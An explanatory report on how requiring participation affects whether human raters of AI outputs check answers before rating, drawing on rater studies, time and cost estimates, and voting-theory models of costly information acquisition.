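# How Required Participation Changes the Checking That Raters of AI Outputs Do

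## What raters do and how they come to be required to rate

Raters are people who judge what AI systems produce. They may be paid contractors, employees, experts, ordinary users or volunteers. Developers use their judgments to train models to give answers closer to what people prefer, and to measure how well a system works. Much of the work reaches raters through intermediaries. For instance, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Meta hires contract workers through two platforms, Alignerr and Outlier, to read people's real conversations with its chatbots.

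Raters differ in how much they check before they answer. Some look up a doubtful claim or run a piece of code before submitting a rating, while others glance at the screen and click. People who don't want to do the work can stay away when rating is voluntary, but when it is required they have to submit something. They might then look more closely, or they might just click.

### From the screen to the training data

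Suppose a rater sees the request "Write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers" and two answers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the count is even. Answer A is a few lines of bare code. Answer B has a friendly explanation, a comment on every line and a worked example using five numbers. But when the count is even, B's function returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, A's function correctly returns 2.5, while B's returns 3.

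The company can ask about this item in several ways. In a pairwise comparison the rater picks the better answer. On a scale the rater scores each answer separately, say from 1 to 7 for helpfulness. In a factual check the rater answers a narrower question, such as whether the function gives the correct result. Pairwise comparison is the standard format for training data, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write the stored record as four things:

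$$(x,\; y_1,\; y_2,\; Z)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $Z$ is the rater's choice, recorded as 1 or 0. If the rater picks A, the company stores the request, both answers and a 1.

Developers have two standard ways to train a language model on such records. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a second model, called a reward model, to give answers numerical scores, with higher scores for the answers raters chose than for those they didn't choose. Then they adjust the language model until its answers get high scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they adjust the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model.

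The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being picked. If A scores one point higher, about 73 percent of raters should pick it. Training works out the scores from the raters' choices. If 90 percent of raters pick A, the best-fitting lead for this item alone is about 2.2 points.

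When a company uses ratings for evaluation, it adds the same click to a tally of wins and losses, and the click need not affect any model. A Google spokesperson told the Guardian, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that its raters' ratings help measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." A bad rating then distorts the company's view of its product rather than the product itself.

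### Informed and uninformed ratings

Checking is whatever a rater does to become informed before judging, which takes time, effort or money. Economists call it information acquisition. A rating is informed if the rater checked first and uninformed otherwise. On the median item, checking means trying both functions on a list with an even number of values, or reading the code closely enough to notice the missing average. A rater who does either will normally pick A. Without checking, a rater sees a bare snippet beside a well-explained one, and may choose at random or choose B because more work seems to have gone into it.

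Uninformed raters who choose at random dilute the informed raters' answers, but those who all go by the same surface feature can outvote them. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, 50 of 100 raters run the code, and 45 of them pick A while five make a mistake. If the other 50 choose at random, another 25 pick A, for a total of 70. The reward model still learns that A is better, although the best-fitting lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.85. If the other 50 all go by looks, they pick B, which then gets 55 choices to A's 45, and the reward model learns to prefer the faulty function.

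Liu and colleagues build their theory on the milder case, which doesn't require bad intentions. In their model, a rater either treats an item carefully, so that the choice follows the preferences of the wider population, or flips a fair coin. They write that exhaustion and lack of expertise are enough to produce poor labels, and they expect unmonitored raters to save effort by answering at random. They also cite earlier work that puts noise in many preference datasets above 20 percent, though a noise rate alone can't show whether a rater misjudged an item or didn't look at it.

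Treating careless answers as coin flips is probably too generous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two existing sets of human ratings and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Inconsistency isn't the same as failure to check, but the result suggests that careless answers won't cancel out even in a large sample.

Some items contain nothing to check. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a generic greeting, on which a rater may have no preference but must still enter a rating. Survey researchers call the result a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. Looking things up would not make the rating an informed one. The median item is an easy case because it has a factual answer, but many ratings mix facts with taste.

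### Three things a company can require

A requirement is any rule that penalizes people for not rating or prevents them from declining, whether through a fine, the loss of work, or a missing skip button. Companies can require people to join the pool of raters, answer every item, and carry out specified checks. Rules about checks stretch the definition slightly because they govern how people rate rather than whether they do, but this report includes them because they are the only ones aimed directly at checking.

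Most raters join by taking a job, sometimes without knowing clearly what it involves. *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025) describes a technical writer in Texas whom a recruiter approached in 2024 about a vaguely titled writing role. Raters hired this way choose the work, even if they are poorly informed about it. Meta gave workers less choice in 2026, when it moved thousands of engineers and product managers into a new unit called Applied AI. Workers it selected had to join or leave the company, and some called themselves "draftees," according to Financial Express' *Meta’s AI overhaul sparks frustration, employees call work ‘soul-crushing’ and ‘repetitive’*, which relays reporting by WIRED. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 6,500 people.

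Meta's draft clearly required employees to join, but it is a much weaker example of requiring people to rate, because the assignments in the Financial Express account are mostly writing coding problems that help train and test models. Stan does describe the work as labelling data, and LatestLY's *Meta Layoffs* reported when the moves began that some employees expected to correct chatbot responses. Meta has since made joining optional, according to The State of AI, a news site.

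Raters who joined freely may still have to answer every item. Some are banned from skipping, as under Google's rule that contractors may not skip prompts outside their expertise. Production targets and timers can also push raters to answer even where skipping is allowed, because time spent reading an item and then declining it may count for nothing. Gramian Consulting's job advert *AI Evaluators for Gemini (US only)* lists meeting "productivity and quality expectations" among the duties, without giving a number. Another advert, Revature's *Entry Level Super Rater*, describes all activity as running against a system timer. Workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied Google with raters, described timers of about five minutes a task, according to a summary by the aggregator Particle News. The two adverts and the summary do not show that raters lost pay or work for skipping items, so they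 are evidence of pressure to keep answering rather than of a ban.

ChatGPT users rate responses largely by choice. OpenAI occasionally shows them two responses to their own question and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes these users as neither rewarded for consistent judgments nor obliged to give them. It also notes that users are attractive as raters because the person who wrote the question often knows the subject better than a hired rater does. Someone who asked for a median function to use in a script may well run both versions anyway.

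Guidelines and job descriptions specify checks for raters to do. Turing, a company that recruits people for AI work, advertised for raters to judge AI responses that draw on a user's connected email, calendar and documents. The duties include identifying incorrect retrieval, missing information and irrelevant responses. A rater can hardly spot missing information without opening the source material, so these duties imply a good deal of checking. But they are described only as problems to identify, so a rater could still report that nothing is missing without opening anything.

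### Why required checks are hard to enforce

A company knows who has joined, and its software can keep a rater from moving on without clicking, but the company usually can't observe checking as easily. In the four-part record of the median item, every rater who picks A leaves the same 1, whether or not they ran the code. Of the 70 raters who picked A when the uninformed chose at random, 45 had tested the functions and 25 had guessed correctly. A choice of B would look more suspicious only to someone who already knew that A was right, and a company that knew this would not need to ask. For this reason, companies plant some items with known answers, called golden questions. Liu and colleagues treat the problem as one of moral hazard, in which careful work takes effort from the rater and the company paying for it can't directly observe the quality. Cai and Li make the same assumption about ChatGPT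 users, whose attentiveness the company can only infer from patterns in their choices.

The obvious remedy is to require evidence that raters did the check. The company could tell raters of the median item to run both functions on 1, 2, 3, 4 and paste the results. This is an improvement, since the easiest way to produce the right output is to do the check. It is harder to do this for close reading, which produces nothing to paste. Raters could be asked to explain in writing why A is better, but they can get that explanation from somewhere other than their own reading. OpenAI has had a similar problem. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that multiple contractors OpenAI relied on to improve its models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The firings show that such substitution is sometimes detected, but not how many cases are missed. Schwartz's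 account doesn't make clear whether these contractors were rating answers or doing other training work.

Closer surveillance helps up to a point. Raters for Meta and other companies already work under it, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Monitoring software can in principle record that a rater opened a source and kept it on screen for two minutes, but not whether the rater read it. Once raters know that the company counts minutes on the page, the easiest way to comply is to leave the page open.

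People who must meet a quota may fill it with useless work. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. More people tried the assistant, but monthly counts bunched at the threshold, and 31 percent of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company revised its incentives and cut the target to 100, query volume fell by 30 percent. Repeated or off-task queries made up about nine tenths of the fall, and the researchers found no statistically significant change in useful queries. The employees were using AI rather than judging its answers, so the percentages don't apply to raters. But raters with a quota have the same incentive to produce whatever is counted. Pointless ratings are also harder to detect than pointless queries, which can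 be recognised by their text, because one click looks like any other.

Managers can easily see how fast a rater works, and a rater under pressure can work faster by checking less. Futurism describes a Google rater who worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while her managers pressed her to go faster. If a guideline calls for looking up every medical claim and the timer allows five minutes, the company will notice an overrun before it notices a skipped lookup.

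### Evidence from raters and evidence from voters

A researcher could test how a requirement changes checking by randomly assigning half the raters to answer every item and allowing the other half to skip items, then logging who opens the sources or runs the code. None of the three studies of AI raters above compares required with optional rating. Liu and colleagues model monitoring and pay, Cai and Li infer attentiveness from users' choices, and Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyse existing ratings. These three papers are too few to show whether anyone has run such an experiment.

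Much of the direct evidence on compulsion comes from research on voting, where abstaining is the counterpart of skipping an item. Like a rater who can't skip an item, a voter who must turn out can read up on the candidates or pick one at random, and the ballot won't show which. This similarity makes the voting research useful for understanding raters, but the conditions differ. Voters make a few choices on a date known months ahead, usually unpaid and in secret, while contract raters make a stream of choices for a wage, often under time limits, for a company that can inspect their answers and end their contracts.

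## Estimating what an informed rating costs

Checking one chatbot answer can take under a minute or more than half an hour, depending on how many facts it contains and how hard they are to look up. A company that sets a time allowance without measuring how long checking takes may be requiring ratings faster than any careful rater could give them.

### Listing and timing the checks

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The answer makes five factual claims: the limit is 4 grams, a second dose can follow after two hours, most adults can take paracetamol with ibuprofen, many cold remedies also contain it, and people who weigh under 50 kilograms may need less. The second claim is wrong because standard guidance is to wait at least four hours. A rater has ten minutes to score the answer for accuracy and write a short reason.

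If reading takes $r$ minutes, each of $n$ claims takes $c$ minutes to check, and scoring and writing take $w$ minutes, the total is

$$T = r + nc + w$$

With 1.5 minutes for reading, two for checking each of the five claims and two for writing, a rating takes 13.5 minutes. The checks alone use up the ten-minute allowance. Reading and writing leave the rater 6.5 minutes, enough to check three claims. If one of the five is false, a rater who picks three at random has a 40 percent chance of missing it. A pairwise comparison has two answers to read and perhaps ten claims to check, which brings the total to about 25 minutes.

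The figure of two minutes per claim is a guess until somebody times the work. A company can ask three or four careful raters, paid by the hour and given no time limit, to work through about twenty typical items and record each lookup and how long it took. It should keep the individual times as well as the average, because an allowance set at the average will be too short for many items, probably including those with the most to check. Raters may be more careful than usual because they know they are being timed, but that is fine because the pilot is meant to measure how long careful work takes.

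Two minutes is probably optimistic, judging by published timings. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators check 1,952 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. For each claim, the annotators read the question and the full answer, went through up to ten web pages that the researchers had already collected, and recorded the passage that settled the matter. This averaged three minutes and cost $2.50 per claim. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking a whole answer would take one rater about 34 minutes and cost the company about $28. Even then, the rater might not be able to tell whether every claim is true, since the pages were inconclusive for 29 percent of the claims in the study.

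Searching for sources doesn't necessarily take longer, but the results may be worse. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 crowd workers to judge single sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini, using whatever they could find online. The workers rated 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. Although they had been asked to put quality before quantity, only 75.1 percent of their ratings matched those of raters specially trained in fact-checking, so spending time on a check doesn't guarantee a correct rating.

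### How much time raters get

Most public information about raters' time limits comes from workers. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* describes a rater of Gemini's output who had dozens of tasks a day and roughly ten minutes for each. The GlobalLogic workers mentioned earlier described timers of about five minutes. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites a Bloomberg report that raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes. According to the passage quoted in OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*, these raters judged answers on subjects such as medication doses without specific expertise.

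A five-minute limit on the paracetamol item would leave a minute and a half after reading and writing, too little for one lookup. A three-minute limit wouldn't even cover the reading and writing. Some tasks contain little to look up, so a short limit doesn't prove that the ratings were uninformed. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. Among those who received an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey also found that 87 percent regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and raters who don't know a subject have more to look up. The survey is small and its sponsors campaign on these workers' behalf, so the exact percentages may not hold for raters generally.

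When a careful rating takes longer than the time allowed, either the company pays for the extra minutes or the rater works them unpaid. Futurism reports that Google's US raters earn $16 to $21 an hour. At $16, a rating that takes 13.5 minutes costs $3.60 in wages, while one that takes ten minutes costs $2.67. If the company pays for ten minutes however long the rater takes, the careful rater's effective wage falls below $12 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a harsher rule, under which a freelancer's client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Under that rule, a rater would be paid in full for a quick guess but not at all for checking all five paracetamol claims.

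### What raters go by when they don't check

A rater who doesn't look anything up can still see how long an answer is, how confident it sounds, how neatly it is laid out and how many sources it cites. The best evidence on length and citations comes from a public website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected 12,652 such votes in seven weeks for *Search Arena* (2025). They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a coefficient showing how strongly it is associated with winning votes.

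The coefficient for length was 0.334. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that is longer by one unit on the researchers' normalised scale would get about 58 percent of the votes. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which corresponds to about 55 percent. Longer answers may deserve some of their advantage because they can contain more useful information. On simple factual questions, where extra words add less, the coefficient for length fell to 0.156.

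The votes for irrelevant citations are harder to defend. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page in a sample of about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones 0.273. Voters who had opened the irrelevant pages would have had little reason to reward those citations, so many voters probably noticed the citations without reading the pages. The analysis is correlational, though, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons.

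The evidence on tone is less direct. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered people's trust in an AI system and made their judgments more accurate. If hedges make people more careful, people probably take the absence of hedges as a sign of reliability. On layout, Miroyan and colleagues say presentation style can shape preferences, but their coefficients for length and citations don't measure it. All this evidence concerns users or study participants. Contract raters might rely on appearances less, because they have guidelines and practice, or more, because they are timed and don't personally need a correct answer.

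### Random errors and errors that lean one way

In the median example, raters who guessed at random only diluted the informed votes, while raters who all went by looks outvoted them. A short calculation shows how many raters must check in each case. Suppose a share $q$ of raters check and pick the better answer with probability $a$, while the rest don't check and pick it with probability $u$. The better answer can then expect this share of the vote:

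$$S = qa + (1-q)u$$

In a large group, the better answer wins if $S$ is above one half. When $u$ is below one half and $a$ is above it, this requires

$$q > \frac{0.5 - u}{a - u}$$

Suppose informed raters are right 90 percent of the time. If the others flip coins, $u$ is 0.5, and any share of informed raters is enough if the company asks enough people. If appearances mislead the others so that only 30 percent of them pick the better answer, more than a third of all raters must check. If appearances mislead all of them, 56 percent must check. The calculation assumes that one answer is better, so it doesn't apply to non-attitudes.

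More raters help when $S$ is above one half, but when it is below, say at 0.45, a larger sample makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. Actual votes probably fall somewhere between random and a complete lean. The votes in Search Arena were not all random, because the coefficients for length and citations would then have been close to zero. Three experts rejudged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

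To estimate $u$ for its own task, a company can give the items that the pilot raters checked carefully to other raters who have too little time to check, and see which answers they choose. If most of the wrong choices are the longer or better-cited answer, the errors are biased toward length or citations. The set must include items on which the longer answer is worse, since otherwise a rater who always picks the longer one will look well informed.

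### Making checks cheaper

If companies supply sources, raters don't have to search for them, and if companies supply only the relevant passages, raters also have less to read. Irons and colleagues tested both with 162 people, who judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group got the full article, another the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and another a language model's explanation of the answer.

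| What raters saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is a calculation from the two before it. If exactly 30 percent of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that raters catch is

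$$d = 0.5 + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

People who read the AI explanations became more trusting, accepting nearly all the right answers but also most of the wrong ones. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so it would conclude that the explanations save 20 seconds a judgment with little loss of accuracy. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer and had told participants that a different AI would check it, so an assistant that set out both sides might do less harm.

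The three paragraphs look like a better tradeoff, since they cut the time by more than a quarter and raters still caught most of the errors. They work less well when the evidence is scattered. When the answer was a list or summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

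Shorter items reduce the time per rating, but splitting one long answer into eleven short items still leaves eleven claims to check. The company saves only if it drops some of them. In the data of Niwa and colleagues, a quarter of the claims directly answered the user's question. Checking only those would take about eight and a half minutes per answer instead of 34, but would cover only 70 of the 250 false claims. It would also miss the wrong two-hour interval in the paracetamol answer, the claim most likely to hurt someone, because the user asked about the daily limit and the interval is a side remark.

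For code, a tool can do much of the checking. In the median example, raters could press a button to run both functions on a few lists, which would take seconds instead of the minutes needed for close reading. But the result depends on which lists somebody chooses. If they all contain an odd number of values, both functions pass, and raters will choose the friendlier answer with more confidence than before. Because every rater sees the same incomplete test, their errors will tend to favor the same answer.

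AI assistance doesn't always save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who saw a language model's suggestions labelled text no faster than those who didn't, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. An extra question about the quality of each suggestion may have slowed them down. Jain and colleagues found that every form of AI help they tried increased the time per task. Their raters could still search the web, so the help gave them more to read. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, by contrast, the paragraphs and explanations replaced the article. Help seems to save time mainly when raters read it instead of the source, and then they depend on it more.

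Jain and colleagues also measured how the help affected accuracy on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least sure. Raters without help were right 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for raters who saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had selected. This second group was no less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. A third group also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Where the AI was right, these raters were 86 percent accurate, compared with 71 percent for unaided raters. Where the AI was wrong, the published averages imply that they were about 45 percent accurate, compared with about 61 percent. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so this group did not do significantly better overall than raters without help.

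When the researchers tested more practised raters on the same set, showing evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. Unaided raters were right 74.1 percent of the time, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. A company would still need to repeat such a test whenever its assistant or its raters improve, because assistance that helps novices can make experienced raters less accurate.

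Another way to use AI is to give raters fewer items. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was high and sent only the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. This cut human checking by about 85 percent and reached 89.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.6 percent for a majority vote of raters on every sentence. Accuracy reached 91.3 percent when raters had the AI's evidence to help them with the remaining sentences. The method depends on the AI being less confident where it is more often wrong. The researchers confirmed this for their system, but another company would have to test its own.

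Raters can also commit to an answer before they see any AI help. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two messages that an AI agent might send and judge whether either leaked private information. Raters first submitted a choice and a written reason. They then saw an AI summary of the differences between the messages, which did not judge privacy, and could revise their answers. Because raters have already read the messages by then, the summary can help them catch oversights but can't reduce the effort of the first judgment.

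## Predicting whether a requirement will make raters check more

Economists have modelled how voters decide whether to gather information when they may abstain and when they must vote. In these models, whether requiring people to vote leads them to gather more information depends mainly on how much effort that takes, how much effort voting takes, and whether all voters want the same result. The models describe voters, so applying them to raters' checking is an inference.

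### A vote between two functions

Suppose three programmers vote on which of the two median functions goes into a tool that all of them will use. They all want the function that works, but at first they have no idea which one it is. Before voting, each can run a quick test, which takes effort $c$ and points to the working one with probability $p$, between one half and one. The majority wins, and a coin flip settles any tie.

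*The Curse of Uninformed Voting* (Großer and Seebauer, 2013) analyses this kind of game and uses it in a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, a check costs 25 points and is right 75 percent of the time. Every member, including those who didn't check, gets 200 points if the group chooses correctly and nothing if it chooses wrongly.

When nobody checks, the group is right half the time and each member's expected earnings are 100 points. If one member checks and the other two abstain, the group is right 75 percent of the time and each member's expected earnings rise to 150 points, before subtracting the 25 points the checker spends on checking. The checker therefore gains 25 points on net, while the other two each gain 50.

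A second check adds nothing on its own. If the two checkers agree, the group does what it would have done anyway, and if they disagree, it flips a coin, so the group is still right 75 percent of the time. A third check raises this to 84.4 percent, which is worth 18.75 points to each member and 56.25 to the group. The member who makes the third check has to give up 25 points, so the group would gain from it but that member would not. Economists call it free riding when people leave others to provide something that benefits everyone.

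A vote is pivotal if it changes the group's result. Checking can only help when the member's vote is pivotal, because otherwise the group would choose the same function anyway. A member deciding whether to check therefore has to consider how often the other votes will be close.

### Why an uninformed member should abstain

Suppose one programmer has tested the functions and votes for A, another abstains, and the third hasn't tested anything. If the third also abstains, A wins and the group is right with probability $p$. If the third votes at random, half the time the vote goes to A and changes nothing. The other half, it creates a tie, and the coin flip is right only half the time. The group is now right with probability

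$$\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

With $p$ at 0.75, this is 62.5 percent instead of 75 percent. Every member loses 25 points on average from the random vote, as many as a check takes.

An uninformed member's random vote never helps the group and can hurt it. When the other votes are tied, it only replaces the coin flip that would break the tie, and when one side leads by two or more, it can't change the winner. When one side leads by a single vote, it can turn that lead into a tie, even though the leading side is more likely to be right than wrong. Großer and Seebauer call this the swing voter's curse, a term from a 1996 paper by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. An uninformed member who cares about the result should therefore abstain even though voting is free, but a requirement to vote prevents this.

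### How many members check

The value of a check depends on how many of the other two members have checked. In the table, uninformed members abstain if they can and otherwise vote at random.

| Other members who checked | Points gained by checking, abstention allowed | Points gained by checking, voting required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 |
| One | 0 | 25 |
| Both | 18.75 | 18.75 |

When voting is required, a member's vote decides the result if the other two split. They split half the time if at least one of them is guessing, and 37.5 percent of the time if both have checked. When they split, a check raises the chance of a correct result from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 50 points. The last column is 50 multiplied by the chance of a split.

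The requirement therefore halves the value of being the only checker, since two guesses can outvote the informed vote. But it also gives members a reason to check even when someone else does, because a member who doesn't check must still vote, and that guess may lead to the wrong result.

Now suppose each of the other members checks with probability $q$. If abstention is allowed, the expected gain from checking is

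$$50(1-q)^2 + 18.75q^2$$

In equilibrium, no member can do better by changing plans alone. If all three check with the same probability $q$, and $q$ is between zero and one, the gain from checking must equal its cost. Setting the expression equal to 25 gives $68.75q^2 - 100q + 25 = 0$, whose only solution between zero and one is about 0.32. So each member checks about a third of the time, and the group is right 67.5 percent of the time.

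If voting is required, the gain is

$$25(1-q)^2 + 25\cdot 2q(1-q) + 18.75q^2 = 25 - 6.25q^2$$

For any positive $q$, this is less than the cost of 25. So the only equilibrium in which all three behave alike is one in which nobody checks, and the group does no better than a coin flip.

In groups of seven with abstention allowed, the same reasoning gives a checking probability of 0.125, or fewer than one check per group on average, slightly less than in groups of three. When voting is required and nobody else checks, the other six members split evenly 31 percent of the time. A check is therefore worth 15.6 points, so again nobody checks. With 100 other members voting at random, the chance of an even split is about 8 percent and a check is worth four points.

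### How much the prediction depends on the cost

The prediction of zero for required groups of three is fragile, because at $q = 0$ the gain exactly equals the cost. The same formulas give very different results at other costs.

| Cost of a check | Checking, abstention allowed | Checking, voting required | Group right, abstention allowed | Group right, voting required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 42% | 89% | 71% | 81% |
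| 22 points | 38% | 69% | 70% | 75% |
| 24 points | 34% | 40% | 68% | 65% |
| 25 points | 32% | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 30 points | 24% | 0% | 64% | 50% |

Members check equally often under the two rules when checking costs about 24.3 points. Requiring votes increases checking at costs somewhat below that and reduces it at higher costs, and from 25 points upward nobody checks when voting is required. At 24 points, the requirement makes members check more but the group choose worse, because members who still don't check vote at random instead of abstaining. A company that found more checking after it banned skipping therefore couldn't conclude that its data had improved.

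The 2013 working paper lists a second equilibrium for required groups of three, in which each member checks with probability $q = 0.615$. This equilibrium results from how the paper's formula weights the cases in which the other two members split. A member whose check points to A can't be sure that A is right, but the formula weights these cases as if A were certainly right, which exaggerates how often another member's check will also point to A. With those weights, the gain from checking is $25 + 10q - 16.25q^2$, which equals the cost at $q = 0.615$. With weights that reflect what the member knows, the gain is $25 - 6.25q^2$, and the second equilibrium disappears. The abstract of the journal version, Großer and Seebauer (2016), *The curse of uninformed voting*, doesn't describe the equilibria, so whether that version kept the second one is unresolved.

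Großer and Seebauer also consider members who make mistakes, choosing the more profitable action more often but not always. In their version, the odds of checking depend on the gap between gain and cost:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\text{gain} - \text{cost}}{\mu}$$

A larger $\mu$ means more mistakes. The paper estimates $\mu$ from its laboratory data at 0.06 of the 200-point prize, or 12 points. With that value, the predicted checking rate when abstention is allowed is 41 percent in groups of three and 28 percent in groups of seven. When voting is required, the corrected formula gives about 47 and 30 percent, compared with 52 and 36 percent in the paper. Mistakes matter most where the gain from checking is close to its cost, as in required groups of three, where a few mistakes raise the predicted rate from zero to nearly half. The model therefore predicts that requiring people to vote would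 increase checking slightly if they sometimes make mistakes.

### When voting itself takes effort

Voting was free in that game, but rating takes a little effort because a rater has to open the item and enter an answer. In *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, Meyer and Rentschler include both a cost of information, $c$, and a cost of voting, $\varepsilon$. Their voters hold different political positions and must pay to learn which of two candidates is closer to their own. This resembles rating by taste, where two raters can read the same answers carefully and still disagree.

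In the voting model, a requirement to vote has two opposing effects on the incentive to become informed. If people may abstain, only informed people have a reason to vote, so anyone deciding whether to become informed must consider both the cost of information, $c$, and the cost of voting, $\varepsilon$. If everyone must vote, they incur $\varepsilon$ whether or not they are informed, so only $c$ affects the decision. But the requirement also adds uninformed votes, which makes each vote less likely to be pivotal and information therefore less valuable.

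Let $D$ be how much better off a voter is if the preferred candidate wins. A pivotal informed vote raises the chance of winning by one half. Let $\Pi_{\text{all}}$ be the chance of being pivotal when everyone votes, and $\Pi_{\text{inf}}$ the chance when only informed people do. A voter who must vote will check if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}D\,\Pi_{\text{all}} \geq c$$

and a voter who may abstain will check if

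$$\tfrac{1}{2}D\,\Pi_{\text{inf}} \geq c + \varepsilon$$

Either way, people with a lot at stake check and people with little at stake don't. The requirement makes more people check if it lowers the stake at which checking becomes worthwhile, which happens when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{c} > \frac{\Pi_{\text{inf}}}{\Pi_{\text{all}}} - 1$$

For example, a requirement that halves the chance of being pivotal increases checking only when voting costs more than information. If voting is free, the left side is zero and a requirement can't increase checking. *Abstentation and Costly Information Acquisition in Elections* (Meyer, 2019) gives a proof of this case.

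Großer and Seebauer's game seems to contradict this, because voting is free there and the requirement still increases checking when a check costs 20 points. The results differ because the members in that game all want the same result, so they can rely on each other's checks when abstention is allowed, and the requirement undermines this. In Meyer and Rentschler's model, other informed voters may want the other candidate, so a voter can't rely on them and the requirement has no free riding of this kind to discourage. Other things equal, a ban on skipping is therefore more likely to encourage checking on factual items than on matters of taste.

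### Small and large penalties

*Can compulsory voting reduce information acquisition?* (Rohde, 2024) shows that the effect of requiring people to vote depends on the size of the fine for abstaining. A small fine always leads more people to inform themselves than voluntary voting does. A fine large enough to bring everyone to the polls increases the number of informed people only if voting costs are high, and reduces it if they are low.

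Her dissertation, *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making* (2022), explains the reasoning with a model in which voters are fined for abstaining. Each voter is equally likely to prefer either option and can pay to find out which they prefer. The price of this information varies between voters, but the cost of voting is the same for all. If the fine is smaller than the cost of voting, people would rather pay it than vote uninformed. But it makes abstaining less attractive, so some people who would otherwise have abstained buy the information and vote. If the fine exceeds the cost of voting, those who are still uninformed vote at random, which makes each vote less likely to decide the outcome.

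Rohde illustrates this with nine voters whose information costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the value of getting the preferred result. Her formulas imply these shares of informed voters.

| Cost of voting | No fine | Fine just below the cost of voting | Fine above the cost of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18.7% | about 25% | 13.7% |
| 0.25 | 10.3% | about 25% | 13.7% |
| 0.40 | 3.6% | about 25% | 13.7% |

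The last column is the easiest to derive. When all nine vote, the other eight split four to four with probability 70/256, or about 27 percent. In that case, voting with information instead of at random raises the chance of winning from one half to certainty, so the information is worth half of 70/256, or 0.137. Only people who can get it for less than that will do so.

Full turnout increases checking in this example if the cost of voting is above about 0.185. But checking is highest when the fine is slightly below the cost of voting, and raising the fine a little further cuts the share of informed voters almost in half. A company can't set a penalty that precisely, especially because the effort of rating differs between raters and items. Still, the result is a reason to try weak pressure before banning skipping.

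Even where a large fine makes more people check, it also adds guesses. With a voting cost of 0.40 and no fine, the nine people cast an average of 0.3 votes, all of them informed. When a large fine makes everyone vote, they cast nine votes, of which about 1.2 are informed. The company would get more informed ratings, but it couldn't tell them apart from the nearly eight guesses.

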